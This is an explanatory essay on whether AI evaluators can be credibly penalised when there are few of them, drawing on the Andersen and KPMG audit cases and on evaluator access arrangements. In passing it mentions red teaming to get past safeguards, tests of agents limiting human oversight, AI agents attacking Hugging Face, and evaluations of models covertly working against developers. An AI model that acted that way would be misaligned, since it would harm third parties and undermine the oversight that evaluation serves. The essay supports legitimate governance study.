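# Keeping AI evaluators open to penalty when there are few of them

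## What AI evaluators do, and what happened when auditors became too few to punish

An AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a company's artificial intelligence models or checks its safety claims and practices. Developers, the companies that train the most capable models, also run their own tests, but outsiders have good reason not to rely on those alone, since a developer has a product to sell and much of the relevant evidence is confidential. Evaluators are meant to provide an independent check, but so far there are few of them. Financial auditing has had a similar shortage of firms for decades. In the 2000s, one large US audit firm collapsed after a criminal charge, and three years later US authorities had to decide whether to bring a charge that might destroy another.

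Four kinds of organization evaluate AI. Nonprofits such as the research group METR measure what models can do. Specialist companies sell testing as their main business. Consultancies offer AI assessments alongside other advice. Government institutes test models for the state and can bring national-security expertise that private organizations mostly lack.

### From access to report

Anybody can question a model that is already on sale, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. An evaluator needs the developer's agreement to examine an unreleased model, its internal workings or records of how the company trained it. Developers usually grant this access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They can also strongly influence when an assessment happens, what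 it covers and whether anyone publishes it.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written by the UK's AI Security Institute before February 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, describes how one government evaluator tests models. The institute begins with a risk model, a specific path from a capability to a harm. For example, a model that codes well might help someone attack critical infrastructure. The institute then picks tests relevant to that path. In automated tests, a second model marks the model's answers to a batch of questions against a rubric that human experts wrote. Other tests let the model act as an agent with tools, for instance to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists spend time trying to get dangerous help from the model or get past its safeguards. Human studies are slower still, because they compare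 people who have the model's help on a task with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

Because models may misbehave as well as be misused, the institute also tests whether a model acting as an agent can carry out chains of actions in ways that might limit human oversight.

In the institute's scheme, a quick automated pass takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. A worrying result leads to another week or two of more manual tests, and a serious one leads to expert red teaming that can last several weeks. The institute says tight timetables, especially before a release, are a key challenge. Tight timetables presumably also make it hard for a second evaluator to step in if the first drops out halfway.

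A test shows only the abilities that the tester can draw out of the model. If an evaluator writes poor prompts, or leaves out tools that a determined attacker would have, the model will look weaker than it is. The institute admitted that it was a long way from being able to claim that it measured the upper limit of a model's abilities. An evaluator that tunes its methods on the same tasks it later scores will instead overestimate the model.

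In many assignments, the evaluator also checks the developer's own evidence. If the developer claims that its safeguards block requests for help with weapons, for example, the evaluator checks whether the company's results support the claim and whether the safeguards hold up under attack. Finally, the evaluator writes a report. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the developer be allowed to correct factual errors but not to influence the conclusions unduly. The developer's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary or a redacted version. Even a sound report can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems.

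A model evaluation examines a single model to find out, for example, how much it could help an amateur make a pathogen. An audit, as Brundage and colleagues use the word, covers the whole company. It examines how well the developer protects its models against theft, what it does with models that it uses only internally, who decides that a release is safe, and whether those people follow the company's written policy. A good model evaluation cannot settle these questions, since a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer. An evaluator may do either or both, but an audit requires much deeper access to confidential material, which gives a careless or dishonest evaluator more to leak or conceal.

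### How an evaluator can fail

The simplest failure is incompetence, where the evaluator misses a dangerous capability because it tested badly. Outsiders can find this hard to distinguish from an honest error. The AI Security Institute thought the science too immature for an independent test to certify a model as safe, so a wrong result does not by itself prove bad work.

Unsafe testing differs because the test itself causes the harm. If an evaluator measures a model's hacking ability without properly isolating the test environment, the model may attack other people's computers. The institute says that directly exploring a capability for large-scale harm would be dangerous, so evaluators often test a harmless substitute.

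An evaluator can also leak a developer's intellectual property or details that would help an attacker. It can soften a finding to keep a developer happy, which is especially hard to catch because public information rarely shows whether the evaluator or the developer toned down or withheld bad results. And it can conceal a conflict of interest, such as a financial tie to the developer. To guard against such conflicts, Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms so that developers cannot shop around for a friendly auditor.

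Better training might cure incompetence, but it will do little to stop an evaluator from softening its findings to win business. Stopping that takes someone able and willing to impose a penalty that hurts. In auditing, prosecutors had to decide twice within a few years whether to impose one.

### Arthur Andersen: from five firms to four

Companies that sell shares to the public must publish accounts, and their managers have an interest in making those accounts look good. US law therefore requires an outside accounting firm to examine the accounts and give an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly. Shareholders and lenders depend on that opinion because they will never see the books themselves. McDonough's *Keynote speech* (2005) notes that under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, only firms registered with a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board,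 may audit a publicly traded company. (William McDonough was the board's first chairman.) A listed company cannot go without an audit, even if it cannot find a suitable auditor.

More than 700 US firms audited public companies in the early 2000s, but very few could audit a multinational. *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress, reported eight such firms in the 1980s. Mergers cut the number to five. One of the five, Arthur Andersen, audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 amid an accounting fraud.

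On 16 October 2001 Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, opened an inquiry the next day. In the Department of Justice's *News Conference* (2002), Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson summarised the indictment of Andersen. It alleged that Andersen partners ordered staff on 23 October to destroy Enron documents, and that the shredding stopped only after the SEC served a subpoena on 8 November. Prosecutors charged the partnership, and at that stage no individual, with obstruction of justice. They made the indictment public on 14 March 2002.

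The maximum sentence was a fine of $500,000 and five years' probation, which was close to nothing for a firm of Andersen's size. Yet reporters at the news conference were already asking about a "death penalty" for the firm and about the roughly 2,300 public companies it audited. Thompson would not say whether prosecutors had weighed the effect on financial markets, but he said it would be unfortunate if anyone could claim to be "too big or too important" to indict. The SEC's chairman said that same day that he expected any effects to be temporary (*Pitt Statement on Andersen Indictment*, 2002).

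Andersen's clients left, a jury convicted the firm on 15 June, and it lost its licences to audit public companies because of the conviction. Some 28,000 people had to find other work, according to Rediff's *Tax fraud* (2005). The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the loss of clients and licences, rather than the fine, had destroyed the firm, and no court could reverse that.

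The market coped because four large firms remained to absorb Andersen's clients and staff. But those four now audited 78 per cent of US public companies, or 99 per cent measured by sales. A fifth large firm was unlikely to appear. The GAO simulated a merger of the next five largest firms, which together held 8.6 per cent of the market. *Too Big to Fail* (Cunningham, 2006) reports that the combined firm would have reached only 11.2 per cent in the best case.

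Companies could also have fewer than four firms to choose from. Independence rules stop a firm from selling most consulting services to a company it audits, so a company that used one of the four as its auditor and another as a consultant had only two others it could switch to. If one of those lacked experience in the company's industry, only one option remained.

### KPMG: the charge that prosecutors put on hold

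KPMG was the smallest of the four. From 1996 its tax practice sold wealthy clients illegal tax shelters that produced at least $11 billion in fictitious losses and cost the US government at least $2.5 billion in tax. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in 2004, and the firm's lawyer, Robert Bennett, warned them that an indictment would start a "death spiral" that would hurt KPMG's clients and the national economy, according to notes described in the ABA Journal's *Posturing Shown in KPMG Notes*.

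On 29 August 2005 KPMG and prosecutors announced a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a criminal charge but postpone prosecution while the company meets a list of conditions. They drop the charge if the company complies and can take it to trial otherwise. The IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005) lists the terms. KPMG admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay $456 million: $100 million in civil fines, $128 million in criminal fines that took away its fees from the shelters, and $228 million in restitution for lost taxes. It also had to shut two areas of its tax practice and accept a government-appointed monitor for three years. Prosecutors separately charged nine individuals. KPMG kept to the terms, and in January 2007 a judge agreed to drop the charge.

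KPMG's penalty was heavy, far larger than the fine Andersen had faced, but the firm survived. A guilty verdict would have barred KPMG from working for public companies, according to Accounting Today's *KPMG agrees to 456m shelter settlement*.

Later accounts are too confident about how far the shortage of audit firms drove the decision. In his *Prepared Remarks* (2005), Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy, and that the department's long-standing principles took such side effects into account. He also stressed KPMG's cooperation and its new compliance programme. He did not mention the number of audit firms, and officials that day avoided any comparison with Andersen. They may have had further motives. Prosecutors had just lost the Andersen case in the Supreme Court, after the firm had already been destroyed.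 KPMG's offence also involved tax shelters rather than its audit practice, as the chief accountant of the SEC (2005) noted, so the case for removing the firm from auditing was weaker than it would have been after a string of false audits.

Allan Koltin, a consultant to accounting firms, told Compliance Week that the government "has no choice but to keep four firms in business." Financial Cryptography's *Accountancy Firms* (2005) reproduces a *Financial Times* passage in which a European Commission official said that having only three firms would be an even bigger problem.

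McDonough's position seems to have shifted. *Big accounting firms not too big to fail* reports that early in his term he said he had told the heads of the large firms that he was not responsible for their continued existence. By September 2005, according to *PCAOB voices concern on 'big four' collapse*, he was saying that "four firms are too few for such a large industry" and that no regulator knew what to do if one failed. *What would happen if PricewaterhouseCoopers, Ernst & Young, Deloitte & Touche, or KPMG were to collapse?*, a report from the same week, says he was also relieved at the KPMG settlement. Because McDonough regulated auditors and did not decide whom to prosecute, his relief is good evidence that the industry's own regulator feared losing KPMG, but only weak evidence of the Justice Department's motives.

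"Too big to fail" had described banks and industrial companies that the government rescued, and by 2004 law professors were applying it to the large auditors. Cunningham used the phrase after the KPMG settlement to warn of moral hazard, the danger that firms which expect mercy take less care. Around 2017 ProMarket, a blog of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, wrote that the largest audit firms enjoyed a "too few to fail" pass from regulators. A firm is too few to fail when it escapes severe punishment because too few others could replace it. This phrase fits KPMG's case better, because if scarcity did protect the firm, its size mattered less than the fact that only three others could do its work.

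Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on McDonough's board, that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. Suppose such a body caught an evaluator hiding a finding about a dangerous model, and only one or two other organisations had the skill, clearance and access to run the same tests before the developer's next release. The body might look for a way to settle instead of revoking the accreditation.

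## When a penalty against an evaluator is credible

An evaluator is sanctionable if some authority has the power to penalize it, the penalty would deter bad work by outweighing what the evaluator gains from it, and the authority would still have the testing it needs afterward. If any one of these conditions fails, the evaluator can escape punishment.

If nobody has authority over an evaluator, the worst it faces for careless work is criticism, though a new law or contract could change that. If an authority exists but can only issue reprimands or small fines, the evaluator can accept them and carry on as before, so the authority needs stronger penalties. Or the authority may already have a severe enough penalty but not dare to use it because too few others could take over the tests. That penalty is usually exclusion, which bars the evaluator from all evaluation work for a time or for good.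 Only in this last case are evaluators too few to fail. A remedy for one case does little for the others. For example, training ten more evaluators will not deter misconduct if no authority can punish any of them.

AI evaluation in the United States mostly lacks an authority that can penalise evaluators. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of developers, and that the bodies which would accredit evaluators or settle disputes barely exist. In September 2026 California passed a law that lets a state agency designate independent verification organisations, which are officially approved bodies that assess AI systems, but no developer has to use one. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from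 2028. Its law calls for competent and financially independent auditors but doesn't specify who approves them.

### A worked example

A simple model helps to show how the conditions fit together. It is an illustration with invented figures and does not come from the audit literature. Suppose an evaluator gains g from a lapse, perhaps by skipping expensive work or by softening a finding so that the developer hires it again. An authority catches the lapse with probability p and then imposes a penalty that costs the evaluator S. If the evaluator cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, the threat deters it when

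p × S > g

Suppose a lapse gains the evaluator $2 million (g) and has a 0.3 chance of being caught (p). If exclusion would cost the evaluator $20 million in lost work, the expected penalty is 0.3 × $20 million, or $6 million, which is more than the evaluator gains. But if the authority does not dare to exclude anyone and will fine at most $4 million, the expected penalty falls to $1.2 million and the lapse pays. With these figures, a penalty deters only if it exceeds g divided by p, about $6.7 million. The $4 million fine would be enough if the authority caught more than half of lapses, but that would be difficult with softened findings, which outsiders can rarely detect.

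The authority also has to weigh the benefit of excluding an evaluator against the cost. Exclusion prevents more bad work by that evaluator and deters the others, but tests go unrun until a replacement is ready. Suppose the benefit is worth $10 million and each month without the tests costs the public $2 million in undetected risks. If a replacement needs three months, the cost is $6 million and the authority excludes the evaluator. If a replacement needs eight months, the cost is $16 million and the authority imposes a fine instead. The law, the evaluator and the offence are the same in both cases, so whether the threat of exclusion is credible depends on how quickly somebody else could do the evaluator's work.

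Economists have estimated part of this cost for auditing. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports an estimate that losing one of the four largest audit firms would lead the others to raise their fees by a total of $300 million to $500 million, depending on which firm disappeared, if smaller firms did not fill the gap. Clients would also lose the option of hiring that firm. A similar estimate for AI evaluators would be much less reliable, because the main loss would be a dangerous capability that nobody found before release, which would matter far more than higher fees.

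Authorities can also overestimate the disruption a penalty would cause. According to Going Concern, a news site for accountants, Michael Power of the London School of Economics told a conference that the crisis after Arthur Andersen's collapse was relatively short-lived and that he saw no real evidence of market failure. If he is right, a regulator might tolerate misconduct for fear of a disruption that would soon pass. But Andersen's collapse reduced the number of large firms from five to four, so it is a weak guide to what would happen if four became three.

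### Why an announced threat may not be carried out

Before anyone has misbehaved, an authority gives up nothing by threatening exclusion, and if the threat works, it never has to follow through. After a lapse, exclusion cannot undo the bad test, and it leaves one fewer evaluator to test the next model. It may prevent future lapses, but those might never occur anyway. An authority can therefore mean its threat sincerely when it makes it and still have good reasons to back down later. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. An evaluator can foresee it and discount the threat from the start.

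William McDonough's change of tone as audit regulator is an example of how the threat of a penalty can lose credibility. He gave the big firms early warnings, but *PCAOB voices concern on 'big four' collapse* reports that in 2005 he said the failure of KPMG, which had more than 1,000 audit clients, would be catastrophic. Any auditor who heard both statements could guess that he would hesitate to impose a penalty that might bring down a big firm.

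A threat can still deter an evaluator that partly doubts it. In the worked example, let q be the evaluator's estimate of the chance that the authority would impose the $20 million exclusion instead of falling back on the $4 million fine. The expected penalty is then 0.3 × (20q + 4(1 − q)), which exceeds the $2 million gain once q is greater than one in six. So an authority that imposes the exclusion only occasionally could still deter this evaluator. The required q rises with the gain from the lapse, and if the lapse were worth $5 million, q would have to be about four in five.

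An authority can also limit in advance its own freedom to back down. Cunningham's article on the large audit firms describes a rule of this kind in US banking law. Since 1991, the agency that insures bank deposits has had to deal with failing banks in the least costly way. It can make an exception for a threat to the whole financial system only if two-thirds of its own board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board agree, and the Treasury Secretary concurs after consulting the president.

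People will believe a rule like that only if they think the authority could stand to follow it. If a law forced a regulator to exclude the only evaluator able to test a dangerous model, the legislature would come under heavy pressure to suspend the law and would probably do so the first time it applied. Cunningham therefore put most of his effort into changing the industry so that a government could carry out the threat without much harm.

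### Cunningham's argument about the Big Four

Cunningham's argument starts from the number of firms. A standard measure of market concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, adds up the squares of each firm's percentage share, and the US guidelines he used treated anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. With shares measured by clients' sales, the index for the audit market was well below 1,000 before the big mergers and reached 2,500 when Andersen collapsed, the same as for four equal firms. With three equal firms, it would be about 3,333. Cunningham accepts that scholars can reasonably disagree about whether eight, five or four firms is best, but he thinks nobody could seriously defend three.

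He infers from this that the government will hesitate to do anything that might destroy one of the four, and he reads the KPMG settlement as a sign of that hesitation. Ascher, in *The Audit Industry* (2008), similarly concluded that regulators appeared to be holding back from disciplining audit firms because there were so few of them. When New York's attorney general sued Ernst & Young in 2010, Sloan, in *Ernst & Young* (2010), told *Fortune* readers not to expect indictments, because they could kill the business "and no one wants that."

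Cunningham argues that it "would not be irrational" for auditors to believe the government would never let their number fall to three. A handful of people on one audit team could do damage by acting on that belief, even if the firm's leaders didn't share it. Cunningham is inferring what auditors would think and has no survey of their views. Hamilton (2010) offers some support from Britain, reporting that the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, thought the largest firms considered themselves too big to fail and expected regulators to be reluctant to act. This evidence is second-hand, but it comes from people who dealt with the firms regularly.

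There is little evidence that auditors take less care when they expect mercy. Cunningham shows that auditing became lax in the 1990s. Companies corrected their published accounts an average of 49 times a year from 1990 to 1997 and 156 times in 2000. Corrections are an imperfect measure, because careful auditors also cause them. The rise also came before Andersen fell and before prosecutors spared KPMG, so it can show that auditors sometimes let their standards slip, but not that they did so because they expected mercy.

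Later research does not support the claim. *Audit Market Concentration and Audit Quality* backs GAO's view that increased concentration was not a current cause for concern. Bleibtreu and Stefani, in *Audit Regulations, Audit Market Structure, and Financial Reporting Quality*, call the evidence of a link between concentration and poor audits mixed. Both works are about the number of firms, but Cunningham's mechanism depends on what auditors believe about punishment, which is much harder to observe.

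Investors could also sue auditors, whatever prosecutors decided, and Ascher regarded huge lawsuits as the industry's greatest weakness. Cunningham reports a model by Eric Talley, another law professor, that estimated the chance of lawsuits driving one of the four firms out of business. If a firm would close after losing $500 million, the chance was 2.2 per cent with five lawsuits and 23.2 per cent with twenty. Auditors therefore probably expected a larger penalty than the government dared to impose, which may partly explain why it is hard to find evidence that they became less careful.

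Cunningham concludes that the industry needs a credible alternative structure that would let a large firm fail without disrupting the financial system. He proposes compulsory insurance of companies' financial statements, which he thinks would also make it easier for new firms to compete. His conclusion can hold even if auditors had not yet become careless, because a government that cannot safely use its most serious penalty already has a problem.

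### How far the argument applies to AI evaluators

There are few qualified evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, most nonprofits, and Kalkar and colleagues write that the pool of skilled people overlaps heavily with developers' own staff. But it should be easier to start an AI evaluator than a global audit firm, which needs staff in every country where it has clients. By contrast, the nonprofit Apollo Research is sending a team of six to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the newsletter writer thezvi.

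A new evaluator needs access, security and trust, which money alone will not buy. Kalkar and colleagues want physical and cyber-security checks on every IVO and its personnel before they handle a developer's secrets. Developers may add their own restrictions. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators who work inside one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Such a rule could leave a developer with very few replacements even if the field had plenty of evaluators.

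A new evaluator can enter quickly when a developer wants one, but the firm best placed to do so may be one that the public has reason to distrust. In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, the consultancy Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an outside evaluator that works inside the developer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against embedded evaluators having other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

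Authorities have so little power over AI evaluators that it is too early to know whether they would be as reluctant to punish one as they apparently were to indict an audit firm. A listed company cannot lawfully go without an audit, so losing its audit firm leaves it in trouble, but while AI testing is mostly voluntary, a developer that loses its evaluator can usually release its model anyway. Excluding an evaluator would not halt a market, which makes it easier for an authority to consider. However, the only result may be less testing, which a developer with something to hide might welcome.

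Compulsory testing would bring AI much closer to auditing's position. Once the Illinois audits begin in 2028, a developer whose auditor has just lost the right to work could break the law through no fault of its own. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require an assessment by a licensed IVO every six months, leaving even less time to find a replacement. Such laws could create the missing authority to penalize evaluators but leave it unable to act without putting developers in breach of the law. I expect lawmakers to notice this difficulty later than the lack of an authority.

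The field is so small that if an authority spared an evaluator, the others would soon hear of it. They might not take less care as a result, though, because most of them are nonprofits. They have no shareholders to enrich, and many of their staff presumably took the job out of concern about AI. An evaluator also has little to offer if nobody believes it. In the model, g may therefore be close to zero for a deliberate lapse. This is the best reason to think Cunningham's worry applies less to AI evaluators than to auditors.

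Mission is less help against incompetence or unsafe testing, since people who believe in their work can still fail to isolate a test environment. It can also lead an evaluator to soften a finding because it believes it must keep its access to do any good. Auditors also had reputations to protect, yet Cunningham thinks they went from watchdogs to lapdogs during the 1990s. He cites the legal scholar Robert Prentice, who argued that people lump the large audit firms together, so a firm gains little by behaving better than its rivals. AI evaluators differ more from one another, which should make good work easier to recognise. But neither mission nor nonprofit status restrains the specialist companies and consultancies in the field.

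Another objection is that an authority can punish individuals and leave the organisation working. GAO recommended a move in this direction after Andersen. It can work in a large firm. McKenna, who writes about the audit industry, recounts that when KPMG audit executives later faced criminal charges, an official reassured markets that he expected no interruption in the flow of audited accounts. But Cunningham notes that the approach backfired in the tax shelter case, where prosecutors' pressure on KPMG led to a violation of the individual defendants' constitutional rights. It is also harder to use on AI evaluators because they are small. KPMG could lose several executives and carry on, but barring two people from a team of six may stop the team's work. Individual bans make most sense for someone who leaked a secret or hid a financial tie, and least sense where the whole organisation cut corners.

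Cunningham's remedy, an industry that can withstand the loss of a firm, would mean having other qualified evaluators ready to take over. Each additional evaluator makes it easier for a public authority to exclude one, but if developers choose their evaluators, it also makes it easier for them to replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top rating for its securities from one agency would go to another.

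### Sanctionable by whom?

A developer can hurt an evaluator by ending its access, and under the model, this threat appears credible. Where testing is voluntary, the developer loses little by dropping an evaluator, apart from some embarrassment if people notice. It does not have to prove misconduct or hold a hearing. It can also drop an evaluator over an honest finding as easily as over a careless one, and ending access over an honest finding is retaliation that does nothing to improve the evaluator's work.

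In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) treat as central to an evaluator's independence who controls the computing power, data, funding and models it relies on, and whether a provider can withdraw them at will. In twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control these resources never achieved more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, since the framework counts an evaluator as independent only if it can continue without a provider's approval. The projects also had little in common with the testing of unreleased frontier models. But the same kind of dependence gives a developer power over an evaluator.

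Retaliation raises g in the worked example. Suppose an honest but unwelcome finding carries a 0.3 chance that the developer ends a relationship worth $15 million to the evaluator. Softening the finding avoids that expected loss of $4.5 million, which raises the evaluator's gain from $2 million to $6.5 million. This is more than the $6 million it expects to lose through exclusion, so even the authority's harshest penalty would no longer deter the lapse. The authority could restore deterrence without raising the penalty if it stopped the developer from retaliating.

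It is hard to say how often developers retaliate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is critical of OpenAI but gives a counter-example. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the company after its AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. They published their findings, and in November OpenAI still chose METR as one of its four outside assessors. But METR is well known, and people would have noticed if OpenAI had dropped it then, so a more obscure evaluator would have less protection. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed.

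A developer may be able to weaken an evaluator without changing its contract. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputed their account and said the employees had broken its rules on sensitive information. If the two are right, other employees will hesitate to talk to evaluators, and an embedded evaluator depends on such conversations.

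The public has no comparable power over evaluators. Investors could at least sue an auditor, but people harmed by a dangerous model have no contract with the evaluator that missed the danger, and they may never see its full report. A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues. That may encourage new evaluators to enter the field, but it would also remove the threat of lawsuits, which auditors still faced when prosecutors held back.

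The public authority can have too much power. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model could help with a serious cyberattack, but its tests are inconclusive. Its staff care enough about giving the warning to accept an expected loss of up to $1 million. If they report the suspicion, the developer will dispute it, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the authority will wrongly find the evaluator careless. If they bury the suspicion in a vague report, almost nobody will be able to tell.

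When the heaviest penalty is a $4 million fine, a clear warning carries an expected cost of $400,000, so the evaluator gives it. If the authority can and will impose a $20 million exclusion for the same supposed offence, the expected cost rises to $2 million and the evaluator writes the vague report instead, so the public learns less. To restore the warning while keeping exclusion, the authority would have to cut its rate of wrongful findings below one in twenty. That is difficult in a young science where competent testers can disagree, though it is easier for a concealed payment or a falsified result than for a disputed judgement about what a model can do.

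## How few evaluators there are

An authority that wants to exclude an evaluator has to know who else is qualified to do the work. A qualified evaluator already has the skill, security clearance, tools and access to test a particular developer's models for a particular risk. The total number of organisations in the field is a poor guide to how many are qualified, because a biosecurity group can't take over a test for deception, and an evaluator that knows OpenAI's systems well may never have worked with Google's. For some combinations of developer and risk, public records list only one private organisation.

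### What system cards reveal

Developers usually release a model with a system card, which describes the model and its results in safety tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, slightly more than two per card. The same outside evaluators recur across developers, and some take money from developers whose models they help to evaluate.

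These figures are a poor measure of effort, because a quick benchmark run can count the same as weeks of red teaming. They also depend on what developers choose to publish. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often mention outside evaluators without naming them, and a confidential government test may not appear at all. The true outside share could therefore be higher than 32 per cent, but an authority can't plan to replace a penalised evaluator with one it doesn't know about.

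The paper also finds that money for outside evaluation comes largely from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources, a concentration significantly greater than chance would produce. For example, METR and FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests how well models' safeguards resist attack, share at least two backers, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) and METR. If a shared donor cut back, several evaluators might shrink at the same time, possibly when an authority needed one of them to replace another.

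The workforce is small too. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. They put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had substantially less. The estimate is rough and mostly leaves out consultancies, which could move people into the field if the work paid.

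### Who tests whom

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed the most about their outside evaluators. OpenAI named the organisations that had tested its o3 model to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades developers on safety. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the government tests, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists Apollo's work on system cards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* covers the agreements of November 2026. Much of the evidence about Anthropic comes from METR's list of its own publications and from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The *SecureBio* entry in an online index to one of Anthropic's system cards adds some detail on biology.

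| Risk | OpenAI's models | Anthropic's models | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber (help with hacking) | CAISI (2025); Irregular, then called Pattern Labs (2025) | Unclear: the US and UK institutes and the consultancy Faculty have wider remits | OpenAI; Future of Life Institute; Brundage and colleagues; CNA |
| Biology (help with pathogens) | CAISI and the UK institute (2025) | SecureBio; Deloitte and Signature Science, which helped to write tests | OpenAI; CNA; *SecureBio* |
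| Deception (working covertly against the developer) | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, Goodfire | METR | Apollo Research; ITPro; METR |
| Autonomy (doing long tasks without help) | METR | METR | METR |

The table is a minimum, because a developer may use evaluators that nobody has named. The entries from 2025 may also be out of date.

Autonomy testing is the most concentrated area. METR published summaries of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It has also reviewed what Anthropic says in its risk reports about the danger of AI automating AI research. If an authority excluded METR, both developers would lose it as an evaluator on the same day, and both would be looking for a replacement.

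OpenAI has four organisations working on deception, but they do different jobs. Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training. Some of these organisations could perhaps learn to do each other's work, but they aren't ready substitutes for one another.

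Evaluators doing the same job can have very different access. METR and SecureBio both work on Anthropic's risk reports, but SecureBio is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons and has much less freedom to publish. An evaluator qualified to check one chapter may be far from ready to take over a whole assessment.

Less is public about the other developers. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments, but not xAI. Brundage and colleagues report that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without saying who did them, and that Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral have used outside assessors less consistently. They knew of no Chinese models that outsiders had tested before release. Chinese limits on sending data abroad and American controls on sharing AI technology would make it hard for a foreign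 evaluator to do such testing.

A developer with no regular evaluator loses nothing if an authority excludes an evaluator. But if a law required it to hire one, it would choose from the same small pool as other developers, and an evaluator that had been one of several options might become the only one with time for the work.

### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Until the autumn of 2026, most outside evaluators had never had access to a developer's live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). In January of that year, Brundage and colleagues described the deepest access they knew of: evaluators had queried unreleased models, read some models' written reasoning and tried versions with fewer safeguards. They had also seen a few confidential documents, received private assurances from companies and conducted one staff interview.

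Anthropic went much further on 15 October, giving six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The METR employees can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

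METR is so far the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic has set up three tiers of access. In the lowest tier, evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. The top tier adds employee-like access. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, though Anthropic said it would consider giving it more access and freedom after its current review. Anthropic also describes its partnership with Faculty as early-stage, and it has held first talks with Hugging Face.

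Anthropic set out four conditions for evaluating the most advanced models: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. An evaluator in the lowest tier needs permission to publish, so it doesn't yet qualify by that standard. An authority that counted every organisation with an Anthropic contract would therefore overestimate how many could replace METR.

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It said assessors would receive what each evaluation needs, which could include source code, training data, unreleased versions of models, monitoring systems and conversations with the researchers responsible. METR sets its own priorities within the training run it will examine. OpenAI agreed to more specific limits for Apollo. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report,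 says the access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because the information looks bad.

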